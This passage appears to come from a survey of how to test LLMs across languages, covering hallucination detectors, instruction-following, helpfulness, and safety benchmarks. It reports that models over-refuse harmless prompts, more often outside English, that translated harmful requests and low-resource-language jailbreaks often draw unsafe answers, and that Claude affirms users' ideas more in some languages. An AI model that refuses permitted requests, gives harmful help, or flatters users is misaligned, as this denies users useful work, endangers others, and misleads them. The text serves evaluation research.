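Planting errors in texts lets testers compare types of error, because they know the type of each one. For *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil and colleagues translated English answers and dialogue summaries into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish with Google Translate, and had native speakers remove bad translations. A language model then inserted one error into each text. An entity error swaps a name, a relation error changes how things are connected (such as their order in time), and a sentence error adds a statement with no basis in the original.

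The tested models saw the original and the altered text and had to name the type of error, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. GPT-4o did best, but it had also inserted the errors. The table gives the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such advantage.

| | Answers: entity | Answers: relation | Answers: sentence | Summaries: entity | Summaries: relation | Summaries: sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
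| English | 94% | 84% | 70% | 87% | 75% | 63% |
| Arabic | 91% | 80% | 67% | 83% | 72% | 60% |
| Turkish | 90% | 79% | 66% | 82% | 71% | 57% |
| Hindi | 86% | 75% | 63% | 78% | 66% | 55% |

Accuracy is 7 to 9 points lower in Hindi than in English, and lower by a similar amount for summaries than for answers. It is 23 to 25 points lower for sentence errors than for entity errors, so the type of error makes about three times as much difference as the language. A single accuracy figure for each language is therefore misleading if the mix of errors differs between languages.

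In this dataset it does differ, because many relation errors in Turkish and Hindi came out ungrammatical and the annotators rejected them. The paper's overall accuracies also need care. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they are about three points higher than the plain average of its accuracies on the three error types for answers, and one to two points higher for summaries.

All of these scores measure how well a model classifies an error when it is told that one is present. A real test also includes faithful answers, which the detector must not flag.

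### Training an evaluator or translating into English

If no good detector exists, a tester can train one on planted errors. Alfano and colleagues had a language model summarise how-to articles, rewrite each article to contradict the original, and summarise the rewritten version. They treated sentences from the first summary as faithful to the original article and sentences from the second as unfaithful. They then had the detector label each sentence and explain the label, trained it on the explanations that came with correct labels, and repeated the process.

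The evaluator was tested on answers that language models had written from Wikipedia articles and people had labelled, so the errors were ones the models had made themselves. Its score is balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful answers and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, and guessing scores 50%.

| Evaluator | English | German | Spanish | French | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
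| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.6 | 57.9 | 61.6 | 63.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B after training | 77.8 | 69.5 | 77.7 | 71.5 | 81.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.3 | 67.9 | 73.8 | 72.1 | 69.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B after training | 78.4 | 70.6 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, no extra training | 79.6 | 76.1 | 81.0 | 75.6 | 76.7 |

Both trained evaluators in the table learned only from English. Averaged across the starting models, training on English alone raised balanced accuracy by 7.8 points, compared with 6.2 for a mix of seven languages and 4.4 for Hindi alone. A model that writes poor Hindi summaries also produces poor Hindi training data, which may explain why Hindi helped least.

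The simpler option is to translate everything into English first, which Alfano and colleagues tried with four untrained models. In German, Spanish and French, translation lowered balanced accuracy in nine of the 12 combinations of model and language, by up to 5.4 points. In Hindi it helped all four models, by 0.7 to 4.1 points. Training helped far more in Hindi. Gemma 2 9B gained 12.3 points from training and 1.4 from translation.

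Translation therefore seems worth trying only when the judge is weak in the language. The judge may well be weak in Swahili or Tigrinya, but the study included no language with as little data as Tigrinya. A translator that turns *saa mbili asubuhi* into "two in the morning" would also introduce an error that wasn't in the answer.

Training only on English doesn't work for every kind of detector. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to factual questions, such as the capital of a county, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. One of their detectors, a small network that reads the answering model's internal activations, transferred poorly when trained only on English but did well when its training data included the language being tested. Alfano and colleagues trained a whole language model that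 reads the text itself, which may be why English was enough.

The same study found that switching from English to a low-resource language often reduced accuracy much less for detectors than for the answering models. A detector can therefore remain useful in a language where the model makes many more mistakes.

### Do low-resource languages bring more hallucination?

Many papers report that models hallucinate more in low-resource languages. The clearest evidence about faithfulness to a given text comes from Thoresen and Smart. They took questions whose answers appear word for word in a Wikipedia article and used GPT-5-mini to write false but plausible answers by changing facts, dates or numbers, aiming mostly for subtle changes. They did this in 215 languages, with 5,000 altered answers in each, and trained detectors for 30 European languages.

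They then gave five models 1,000 ordinary questions, with their articles, in each of four languages. Each cell shows the share of tokens the detector flagged, then the share of answers with at least one flagged token.

| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3% / 7% | 9% / 17% | 17% / 52% | 36% / 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1% / 2% | 3% / 4% | 8% / 12% | 17% / 26% |
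| Gemma 3 12B | 2% / 3% | 5% / 6% | 8% / 13% | 20% / 27% |
| Cogito Qwen 32B | 1% / 1% | 5% / 6% | 7% / 9% | 18% / 18% |
| Cogito Llama 70B | 2% / 3% | 5% / 6% | 7% / 8% | 15% / 19% |

The languages rank in the same order for every model on both measures. Larger models do better up to a point, but the 70-billion-parameter model's token rate is still several times as high in Icelandic as in English.

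Ul Islam and colleagues, however, found no correlation between the rate of unsupported tokens in a language and either the amount of web text in that language or the size of its Wikipedia. They collected answers from 11 open models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, to 51,133 questions in 30 languages. They used a detector to mark unsupported tokens and corrected the counts for its mistakes. The models' average rates ranged from 7 to 12 per cent. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate of any language, at 5.8 per cent, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8 per cent.

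The two studies measure different things. Thoresen and Smart gave the models the article. Ul Islam and colleagues describe their task as open-domain question answering and used the article to check the answers, so their rates are closer to measuring how often answers are false than how often they are unfaithful to a source. A model's knowledge of a topic may depend little on the language of the question, while its ability to read a passage and copy out the answer may depend on it a lot, but neither study tests this.

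Answer length can also affect which language looks less faithful. Ul Islam and colleagues found that models write longer answers in languages they handle better. If a model writes 200 words in English with 7 per cent unsupported, and 80 words in Swahili with 10 per cent unsupported, the Swahili answer has the higher error rate but the English answer contains more unsupported words (14 against 8). In the study's data, longer answers contained more errors in total, but length had almost no relation to the error rate per token (a correlation of −0.05).

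The share of answers with an error is especially sensitive to length, because one false alarm is enough. If a detector wrongly flags each token with probability $f$, independently of the others, a fully faithful answer of $n$ tokens gets flagged with probability

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

With $f = 0.005$, that is 10 per cent for 20 tokens and 18 per cent for 40. A language whose words split into twice as many tokens could therefore have nearly twice the answer rate even if the model were perfect. The token rate is less affected, because splitting adds to both the flagged tokens and the total. It rises only if the unsupported words, such as rare names, split into more tokens than the other words do.

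Detector quality is harder to rule out as a cause. Thoresen and Smart's detector labelled 90 per cent of tokens correctly in Danish and 89 per cent in German when tested on planted errors, so it probably doesn't explain the gap between those two languages. They don't report its accuracy in Icelandic, which has the largest gap. A detector can be much less accurate in one language than in another. EuroBERT, which they also tried, was 88 per cent accurate in Danish and 68 per cent in German.

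Even 90 per cent accuracy is not very high for this purpose. The detector mislabelled about 10 per cent of the Danish test tokens, but flagged only 7 or 8 per cent of the tokens in the four larger models' real Danish answers as unfaithful. If it wrongly flags tokens in real answers at a similar rate, most of the flagged tokens could be faithful.

So models do not always hallucinate more in low-resource languages, at least by the measures in these studies. The evidence suggests that they are less faithful in Danish and Icelandic when answering short questions about a passage, but the size of the gap is uncertain. To make such a comparison convincing, a tester could ask for answers with a fixed number of sentences, report both rates and the average answer length, and have native speakers check the detector in each language.

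### From planted errors to natural ones

Planted errors are easy to produce, and they come with labels even in languages with few annotators. They are good for training detectors, as Alfano and colleagues' results on natural errors show, and for finding which detector misses the fewest errors of a known kind. They can't be used to measure how often a model makes such errors on its own.

For that, ul Islam and colleagues combined the detector's results on real answers with its accuracy on planted errors. They used its **precision**, the share of flagged tokens that really are errors, and its **recall**, the share of errors that it flags:

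$$\text{estimated rate} = \frac{\text{precision} \times \text{flagged share}}{\text{recall}}.$$

The difficulty is that precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of unsupported tokens and wrongly flags 5 per cent of supported ones. In a test set where 30 per cent of tokens are planted errors, its precision is 87 per cent. In real answers where 5 per cent of tokens are unsupported, it flags 8.75 per cent of them, and its precision is only 46 per cent. Putting the test-set precision into the formula gives

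$$\frac{0.87 \times 0.0875}{0.80} \approx 0.095,$$

nearly twice the true rate. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity avoids this particular problem, because neither depends on how common errors are.

The detector's score also depends on which labels it is tested against. In German, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 89.5 out of 100 against GPT-4's list of inserted errors but 65.0 against the human annotations. In Turkish, it fell from 86.4 to 72.5. Both sets of labels covered the same text, so even the lower scores measure how well the detector finds inserted errors.

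Ul Islam and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because rates based on GPT-4's labels and on human labels correlated at 0.83 across five languages and three models. But both sets of rates use the same flagged tokens, so some correlation is inevitable. The choice of labels can still create a gap between languages. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated rate was 11.8 per cent in both Turkish and Russian with GPT-4's labels, but 13.2 per cent in Turkish and 10.0 per cent in Russian with human labels. The spread between repeated runs was larger than this gap, so it would be unwise to rank either language above the other.

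Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. The annotators thought 41 per cent of the errors they marked were likely to fool a reader and 47 per cent were unlikely to. How much easier planted errors are to spot probably varies by language, since a model that writes clumsy Hindi will write clumsy errors too.

These datasets leave out natural errors that arise only between languages. Thoresen and Smart kept the article and the answer in the same language, and Abdaljalil and colleagues did the same with their original and altered texts. A model working from English to Swahili might turn "8 a.m." into *saa nane*, which literally means "hour eight" but refers to two o'clock. To find out how often models make this error, the tester needs Swahili speakers who read English to label a random sample of real answers.

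## Testing helpfulness across languages

Suppose a patient asks in Swahili for a dosing timetable short enough to send as a text message. If the model only repeats the leaflet's limit of three tablets in 24 hours, she still has to work out the timetable.

Testers can give the model instructions that a program can verify, such as a limit of 160 characters. This check takes little effort and is repeatable, but a reply can keep to the limit and still be nonsense. Testers can instead ask a person or a model judge which of two answers is better. This takes the whole answer into account, but the preferred answer may still be bad, and judges are more reliable in some languages than in others. Testers can also study real conversations, which contain the requests people actually make, but testers don't control who asks what in which language.

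### Instructions that a program can check

The usual starting point is IFEval, an English test from 2023 with 541 prompts. Its prompts give instructions such as to include certain keywords or reply in a particular data format. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025) describes a Finnish version made with DeepL. This version omits the 31 prompts that ask for a reply in a language other than English, because the model being tested handled only Finnish and English. IFEval has a strict score, which is based on each reply exactly as written, and a loose score, which allows for minor changes to the reply.

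Many of these rules don't work in other scripts. "Write in capitals" can't be followed in Japanese, Arabic or Hindi, which have no capital letters. Japanese, Chinese and Thai don't normally put spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces may count a whole Japanese paragraph as one word. Even where word counts work, the same count can require different amounts of content in different languages. Swahili *nitakupigia* is one word, while its English translation, "I will call you", is four.

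Punctuation causes similar trouble. A program that checks a "no commas" rule by searching for the English comma will miss the Arabic and Japanese ones. If it counts sentences by full stops, it will find none in Hindi text that ends each sentence with a vertical stroke. A tester can catch such faults by asking a native speaker to write some replies that obey each rule and some that break it, then running the program on them.

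Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *M-IFEval*, built a test for French, Japanese and Spanish with a native speaker in charge of each language. They dropped the word-count and capital-letter rules for Japanese and added rules specific to each language, such as using the informal French "you", opening a Spanish question with the correct mark, or avoiding katakana, one of the Japanese scripts. The strict scores of four of their eight models, in per cent, were:

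| Model | English (IFEval) | Spanish | French | Japanese | Japanese-only rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 75.7 | 61.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.1 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 77.0 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 89.8 | 87.8 | 70.4 | 55.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 86.0 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 65.9 | 54.5 |

GPT-4o had the highest English score of the eight models but ranked fifth by average score across the other three languages. A developer who used the English scores to choose a model for Japanese customers would have picked the wrong one.

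The low Japanese scores don't necessarily mean the models follow Japanese instructions badly. On the rules that Japanese shares with English, o1 scored 84.8, close to its English score, so most of its gap comes from the added rules. Sonnet scored 81.2 on the shared rules, which is further below its English score. The English test also used different prompts, so these comparisons aren't exact.

The ten lowest-scoring rules were each specific to one language. Models avoided katakana in 14.3 per cent of cases when told to, and never used "ñ" the exact number of times requested. Dussolle and colleagues contrast this with high English scores on instructions such as using the letter "c" at least 60 times. But a long answer can meet that minimum almost by accident, whereas using a letter exactly five times requires counting. They concede that such requests can be unnatural. Models did well at adding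 French accents and Spanish question marks, which users are more likely to care about.

Some scores are based on few items. The percentages for the Spanish-only rules imply just 24 instructions, so each instruction is worth about four percentage points.

Multi-IF, an earlier benchmark, extended IFEval by translating its 25 types of instruction into seven languages and spreading them over three-turn conversations. According to *SEIF* (2026), all the leading models of the time failed more often with each extra turn, and error rates were particularly high in languages with non-Latin scripts. *CAPITU* (2026), which introduces a test for Brazilian Portuguese, argues that Multi-IF keeps English cultural references and cannot test linguistic features that English lacks.

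Newer tests involve more work on each language. For *IndicIFEval* (2026), which covers 14 Indic languages, native speakers checked the translated prompts for quality and cultural fit. *MaXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 languages with 1,667 tasks and combines program checks with a model judge. *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) adds images and has separate checking rules for Chinese and English.

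### Checking whether the task got done

A program can also check something closer to real usefulness if the task has a clear goal. In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) had nine models play 14 dialogue games in 30 languages. In Taboo, for example, one copy of the model describes a word without using certain related words, and another copy tries to guess it. The program compares the guess with the word, so nobody has to write or translate a reference answer.

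Each model gets two scores: the share of games it finishes without breaking the format rules, and how well it does in those games. The overall score is their product. A model that finishes 90 per cent of its games with a quality of 80 gets 72, and so does one that finishes 80 per cent with a quality of 90. The two scores need separate columns because following the format and solving the task are different problems.

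| Overall score | English | Spanish | Romanian | Irish | Maltese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 85.2 | 74.1 | 84.9 | 92.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 62.0 | 61.9 | 40.5 | 45.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.6 | 45.1 | 36.0 | 19.3 | 12.3 |

The open models' scores drop sharply in Irish and Maltese, while the two commercial models' scores do not. Among the EU languages, the commercial models score lowest in Romanian and Spanish, which is odd because both languages have far more text on the web than Irish or Maltese.

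The test material may be responsible. GPT-5.2 translated the games and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected them, but native speakers checked only six languages, which did not include Spanish or Romanian. The Taboo words also differ between languages, so some lists may be harder. Hakimov and colleagues point out that in every language at least one model completed 86 per cent of its games. This rules out badly broken files, but the games could still be harder in some languages than in others. Each model also played only one run per language.

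The study also found that the median language other than English cost 31 per cent more to run than English and scored 10 per cent lower. Even if a model answers equally well in two languages, it can serve one group of users worse if the developer limits the length or number of answers because of the higher cost.

### Choosing between two answers

Most open-ended requests have no single goal that a program can check, so testers compare answers. Suppose two models answer the 200 leaflet questions in Swahili, and a rater prefers model A's answer 90 times, model B's 60 times, and calls 50 ties. A common rule counts each tie as half a win:

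$$\text{win rate of A} = \frac{90 + 0.5 \times 50}{200} = 57.5\%.$$

Some papers instead report the difference between the two models' win rates, which here is (90 − 60) ÷ 200 = 0.15. The difference ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the models won equally often.

Neither figure can be compared between languages. If A's and B's answers both deserve nine out of ten in English, A's win rate will be about 50 per cent. If A drops to five in Swahili and B drops to two, A will win nearly every time, so its win rate will go up even though its answers are much worse.

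*Déjà Vu* (Kreutzer, Briakou et al., 2025) compared Aya Expanse 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B on 500 prompts in each of 23 languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. Aya's win rate minus Qwen's was −0.21 in English and 0.93 in Hebrew. This shows that Aya is a much better choice than Qwen for Hebrew, but not that Aya's Hebrew is better than its English. A tester could check that by asking bilingual raters to compare Aya's Hebrew and English answers to the same question, or by scoring each answer separately against a fixed rubric.

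*Déjà Vu* argues that people who test chat models are repeating problems that researchers in machine translation have already worked on for decades. One of them is sample size. In the comparison of Aya with Qwen, a few Hebrew prompts were enough to establish a winner, but 300 Chinese prompts were not. For a win-rate difference of $d$ on $n$ prompts with no ties, the 95 per cent margin is roughly

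$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1 - d^2}{n}}.$$

If the true difference is 0.10, the margin of error is 0.11 with 300 prompts and 0.05 with 1,500. Translation researchers usually find that about 1,500 source texts are enough to rank even systems of similar quality. Most multilingual tests of open-ended answers have fewer than 500 prompts per language.

Testing many languages also produces false alarms. With 23 languages and the usual 5 per cent threshold, about one language will show a "significant" difference by chance even if the two models are equally good in every one. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. Kreutzer and colleagues add that a large enough test can detect differences too small for any user to notice, so the size of a difference matters as well as its significance.

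Their other main warning is about translated prompts. They took 250 prompts that people had written in Arabic, Chinese, English, Portuguese and Turkish, and had four systems translate them into another language and back. Aya's average lead over Gemma 2 9B was 0.18 on the original prompts. The lead grew by 0.14, to 0.32, when the translator was Aya Expanse 32B, a larger relative of the model being tested, but by only 0.02 to 0.06 with the other three translators.

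Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that Aya copes better with translated wording because it saw more of it in training. The large effect of translations by a model related to Aya suggests that a model may instead handle prompts better when a similar model has phrased them. Translation quality alone doesn't explain the result, since NLLB's translations had nearly the same quality score as the related model's but shifted the lead by less than half as much. A tester who has to translate should therefore avoid a translator related to any of the models being compared.

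The checks are possible only if other people can see what the tester did. According to Slator's *What AI Translation Can Do to Improve Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, *Déjà Vu* also recommends that testers publish the exact prompts, code, outputs and version details.

### Answers in the wrong language

A single helpfulness score does not show whether a Swahili speaker got a correct answer in English or a wrong answer in Swahili, which are different problems. Here are invented results for 100 Swahili questions.

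| Language of the answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 68 | 12 |
| English | 14 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 1 |

A judge would rate 85 per cent of the answers helpful if it ignored their language, but 68 per cent if it required Swahili. The developer needs both numbers because the problems behind them may need different fixes. If the model gives helpful answers in the wrong language, adding a line to its standing instructions may fix this, but a model that misinterprets Swahili probably needs more training.

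Researchers often leave replies in the wrong language out of their results. *Could We Have Had Better Multilingual LLMs* (2024) excluded translation requests that included no example translation, because earlier work had found that models often answered them in the wrong language. This makes sense for measuring translation quality, but users do send such requests. Rule-based checks can also miss the problem. For example, a check for a 160-character limit will pass a short English reply to a Swahili question.

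The tester first has to decide which language the answer should be in. It is reasonable to expect the language the user asks for or, if she doesn't mention one, the language of her question, even if she is asking about a leaflet in English. Software can then identify the language of most answers. It is less reliable for an answer such as "3", for Serbian and Croatian, and for Hindi in Latin letters, so someone who speaks the language should check the uncertain cases.

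Answers that mix languages take some judgment to grade. An English drug name in a Swahili sentence is normal, but a reply that switches to English halfway through is not. If the user mixes Hindi and English, a mixed reply may be the most natural.

### How safety training affects helpfulness

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests, or answer them but leave out useful detail. Counting refusals detects only the first problem.

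Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tried to measure both effects. They compared four open models with altered copies that seldom refuse. They used 300 harmless but sensitive-looking prompts from three over-refusal tests, and GPT-4o translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then compared each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. The "safety cost" is the win rate of the altered copy:

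$$\text{cost}_L = P(\text{altered copy preferred over original} \mid \text{language } L).$$

Comparing each model with its own copy in the same language is meant to cancel out the model's general weakness in that language. The results were:

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost elsewhere | Difference | Difference with answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 | +13.3 |
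| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28.4 | 39.3 | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 | −5.9 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that users of other languages consistently bear a higher cost than English users. Their averages support this for two of the four models, but for Qwen3 the average cost is higher for English users.

A cost below 50 means that the judge preferred the original, safety-trained model to the altered copy. This happened in every language for Gemma and Qwen 2.5, though by a smaller margin outside English, so "cost" is a slightly misleading name. The alteration may have damaged the copies, since Gemma's copy lost a few points on ordinary ability tests. But that damage was slightly greater outside English, which should have narrowed the gap between English and other languages rather than created it.

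Two of the paper's checks strengthen the finding for Gemma and Qwen 2.5. About 70 per cent of the difference remained when the researchers used only answers of similar length. On 300 requests with nothing sensitive in them, the difference shrank to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen 2.5. So most of the gap seems to occur on prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

Refusals account for much of it on OR-Bench-Hard, the test whose prompts are closest to the borderline. Each figure below is the percentage of 100 harmless prompts that the original model refused.

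| Model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 22 | 37 | 53 | 46 | 33 | 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 12 | 25 | 26 | 25 | 25 | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B (with reasoning) | 17 | 22 | 16 | 14 | 9 | 10 |

Gemma's refusal rate in Vietnamese is more than twice its English rate, a gap too large to be chance. But a small translation error can make a model refuse a borderline prompt, and native speakers checked samples only in Korean and Chinese. On the two easier tests, refusal rates differed much less between languages, and the judge mostly preferred answers that were more practical or comprehensive.

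Llama's average also leaves out French and Ukrainian, which appear in the paper's fuller results. Llama refused 33 per cent of the hardest prompts in French, compared with 10 per cent in English, and its French cost was about 10 points higher. A different choice of languages would have made Llama look less consistent across languages.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 loses less helpfulness outside English because its safety training often fails to take effect there. They trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model, replacing ordinary multilingual examples with English safety examples in one of them. The loss of helpfulness was 57.9 in English and averaged 41.6 in four other languages, so English safety data can affect English answers most. But the released Qwen3 gave harmful answers to about 7 per cent of harmful prompts in English and between 3 and 10 per cent in the other languages,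 which is only weak evidence that its safeguards fail outside English.

The method requires models that researchers can alter, so outside researchers can't apply it to GPT, Claude or Gemini. The four models date from 2024 and 2025. The judge was told to ignore the language of the answer, so a refusal to help in Thai counts as a loss but an English answer to a Thai question does not.

### Manner in real conversations

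Prompts written for a test show little about how a model treats people who ask for advice on a job or a quarrel with a friend. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examines 309,815 real conversations in the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai. The conversations took place over two weeks in May and involved trade-offs or subjective judgment, according to The Decoder. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each account for a third of them, or roughly 5,000 conversations per model in each language.

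Claude labelled each conversation, marking which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in the replies. It also recorded the user's values, the task and the topic. Anthropic then looked for values that tended to appear together and reduced them to four axes, which account for 15 per cent of the variation.

| Axis | Leaned towards the first in | Leaned towards the second in |
|---|---|---|
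| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most across languages in warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour, and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic points out that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who show Claude the same business plan could get different impressions of its quality.

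Anthropic adjusted for task, topic and the user's values, so the pattern isn't simply due to Hindi speakers asking for more personal advice. But it didn't adjust for who the users were. Suppose Claude is warm in 60 per cent of conversations with students and 20 per cent of those with professionals, whatever the language. If students make up 70 per cent of Hindi users and 30 per cent of Russian users, and the rest are professionals, Claude will be warm in 48 per cent of the Hindi conversations and 32 per cent of the Russian ones, a 16-point gap caused entirely by the mix of users.

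People who write to Claude in Hindi may also differ from Hindi speakers who write to it in English. Because Claude assigned the labels, it may have counted polite forms that Hindi grammar requires as warmth.

A tester could separate these explanations with parallel prompts, for example by sending the same business plan in Hindi and Russian, with no clues about the sender, and having native speakers rate the replies. This would isolate the effect of the language, although it would reveal less about what typical users experience. Testers could use conversation logs to find differences worth testing, then run controlled experiments to find their causes.

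### When a difference in manner is a defect

Anthropic says it doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable, because conversational norms differ between languages. An opening that sounds polite in Arabic may sound padded in Dutch, and giving every user a translation of the English reply would also be a failure.

A useful test is whether the difference changes what the user learns. If the Hindi reply to the business plan begins with praise but still points out that the rent exceeds the expected income, the warmth is probably fitting. If it leaves out the rent, the Hindi user has received worse advice. Likewise, a short Arabic answer about the leaflet may suit the reader, but not if it omits the five-day limit.

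Testers can list the points that any good answer must include and check for them in every language, ignoring tone. Native speakers can then rate the tone without seeing the English reply, so that English manners don't become the standard. Testers need more than one rater, because a student and a retired judge may want different forms of address.

Another useful check is whether users can change the model's manner. If a user asks in Hindi for blunt criticism and still gets mostly encouragement, while the same request works in English, the model is failing to follow her instruction, even if local norms favor encouragement.

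## Testing safety across languages

A user who asks in Swahili for help poisoning a relative should get a refusal, just as she would in English. Researchers published the first large tests of this in 2023 and found that models were less safe in languages other than English.

### The first results and what has changed

*All Languages Matter* ran the XSafety prompts on four models of the time. The percentages of unsafe answers were:

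| Model | English | Average elsewhere | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1.0 | 15.9 | 37.4 (Bengali) |
| PaLM 2 | 10.3 | 18.7 | 29.9 (Japanese) |
| Llama 2 | 14.6 | 23.6 | 36.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 6.0 | 33.4 | 81.6 (Bengali) |

In MultiJail, too, unsafe answers were generally most common in low-resource languages. The link with resource level was weaker in XSafety. Bengali and Hindi had the highest average rates of unsafe answers, but Japanese came third, even though the usual ranking puts it in the best-resourced class. XSafety attributes these results to the scarcity of all three languages in the models' training data.

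Some of the gap may come from the scoring. Google Translate translated the answers into English, and ChatGPT then labelled each one safe or unsafe. Annotators checked 1,400 of these labels and found 88.5 per cent correct. Only 1 per cent of ChatGPT's English answers were labelled unsafe, so few of those can have been wrongly flagged, but poor translations may have caused more errors for Bengali answers. There was also no separate label for nonsensical answers.

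Some recent models show much smaller gaps. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, the score across all four languages was 0.03 lower than the English score on average, for the 12 models that did not score perfectly. This understates the gap a little, because English makes up a quarter of the four-language set. The average for the other three languages is

$$\frac{4 \times \text{overall score} - \text{English score}}{3},$$

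so the true gap is a third larger, or about 0.04. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it is 0.16 rather than 0.12. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 throughout, which means that a harder test would be needed to find any weakness in one language.

Four languages are also too few to settle the question. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still warned that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in lower-resource languages and prompts that mix languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found large differences between open models. Translating a set of direct harmful requests raised Olmo's rate of unsafe responses from 0 to 13.7 per cent, while Llama was most vulnerable in English.

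### Refusal or incomprehension

*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) used the two measures described earlier to separate refusal from incomprehension in GPT-4's answers to translated harmful prompts. The measures are the share of answers that are relevant and the share of relevant answers that are harmful. The last column is the product of these two shares.

| Language | Relevant answers | Harmful share of relevant answers | Unsafe rate |
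|---|---|---|---|
| French | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Armenian | 82% | 26% | 21% |
| Hausa | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Igbo | 72% | 38% | 27% |
| Kamba | 65% | 28% | 18% |

GPT-4 had a lower unsafe rate in Kamba, a Kenyan language, than in Armenian because more of its Kamba replies were irrelevant. Its relevant replies were harmful about equally often in both languages.

A weaker model can give fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages because it understands fewer of the prompts. Shen and colleagues also tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. In the high-resource languages, 91 per cent of answers were relevant, and 36 per cent of those were harmful. In the low-resource languages, only 37 per cent were relevant, but 57 per cent of those were harmful. Multiplying these averages gives unsafe rates of roughly 32 per cent for the high-resource group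 and 21 per cent for the low-resource group. A table with only the unsafe rates would make the model look safer in Hausa and Urdu than in English and Spanish.

Newer models can have the same problem. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that Aya 101's unsafe rate was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English. The paper attributes this to the model's very low comprehension of Yoruba, which it scored at 0.28 out of 1. Low comprehension does not explain the results for GPT-4o mini, whose unsafe rate rose from 18 per cent in English to 41 per cent in Yoruba.

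XL-SafetyBench shows that mainly weaker models fail to understand prompts. The correlation of −0.81 between unsafe answers and irrelevant replies, mentioned earlier, is for local models. Choi and colleagues also found that four of seven local models with unsafe rates below 35 per cent gave more irrelevant replies than refusals. The ten leading international models gave almost no irrelevant replies, so the low unsafe rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2.8 per cent) and Claude Opus 4.6 (5.9 per cent) reflect refusals, at least in these ten fairly well-resourced languages.

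### Counting invalid answers

A model that fails to understand a harmful request can appear either unsafe or safe, depending on the scorer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) sent 50 harmful requests in low-resource languages to three models and scored the same 150 cases with different scorers. A scorer that looks for refusal phrases counted 96.0 per cent as successful attacks, a fine-tuned classifier counted 62.7 per cent, and a third scorer counted 2.7 per cent. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

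The tester should label an answer invalid if it only repeats or translates the request. If a model correctly refuses a Swahili request in English, the tester should still count the answer as a refusal but record the language. The tester also needs a rule for partial help, which XL-SafetyBench counts as unsafe.

The results table should give the unsafe, refusal and invalid rates. Even with these rates, the percentage of relevant answers that are harmful is unreliable if few answers are relevant, because the model may have given relevant answers only to the simplest prompts.

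When a study excludes some answers, reporting the lowest and highest possible unsafe rates is more honest than reporting only the rate among the remaining answers. Choi and colleagues excluded 100 of the 450 answers from CroissantLLM, a French and English model, because of technical faults. Of the other 350, 28 (8.0 per cent) were unsafe. The rate for all 450 would be 6.2 per cent if every excluded answer were safe and 28.4 per cent if every one were unsafe. Across the whole study, however, counting all excluded answers as unsafe changed the correlation only from −0.81 to −0.79.

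*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* audited 185 answers and found that two model judges agreed with people more often on whether an answer was a refusal than on whether it gave unsafe help. This difference is another reason to report the rates of refusal and unsafe help separately.

A simple control is to send harmless requests that match the harmful ones in language, length and difficulty. If the model can't explain in Yoruba how to store a medicine, its failure to explain how to misuse one is weak evidence of safety.

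### Conditioning on a safe English answer

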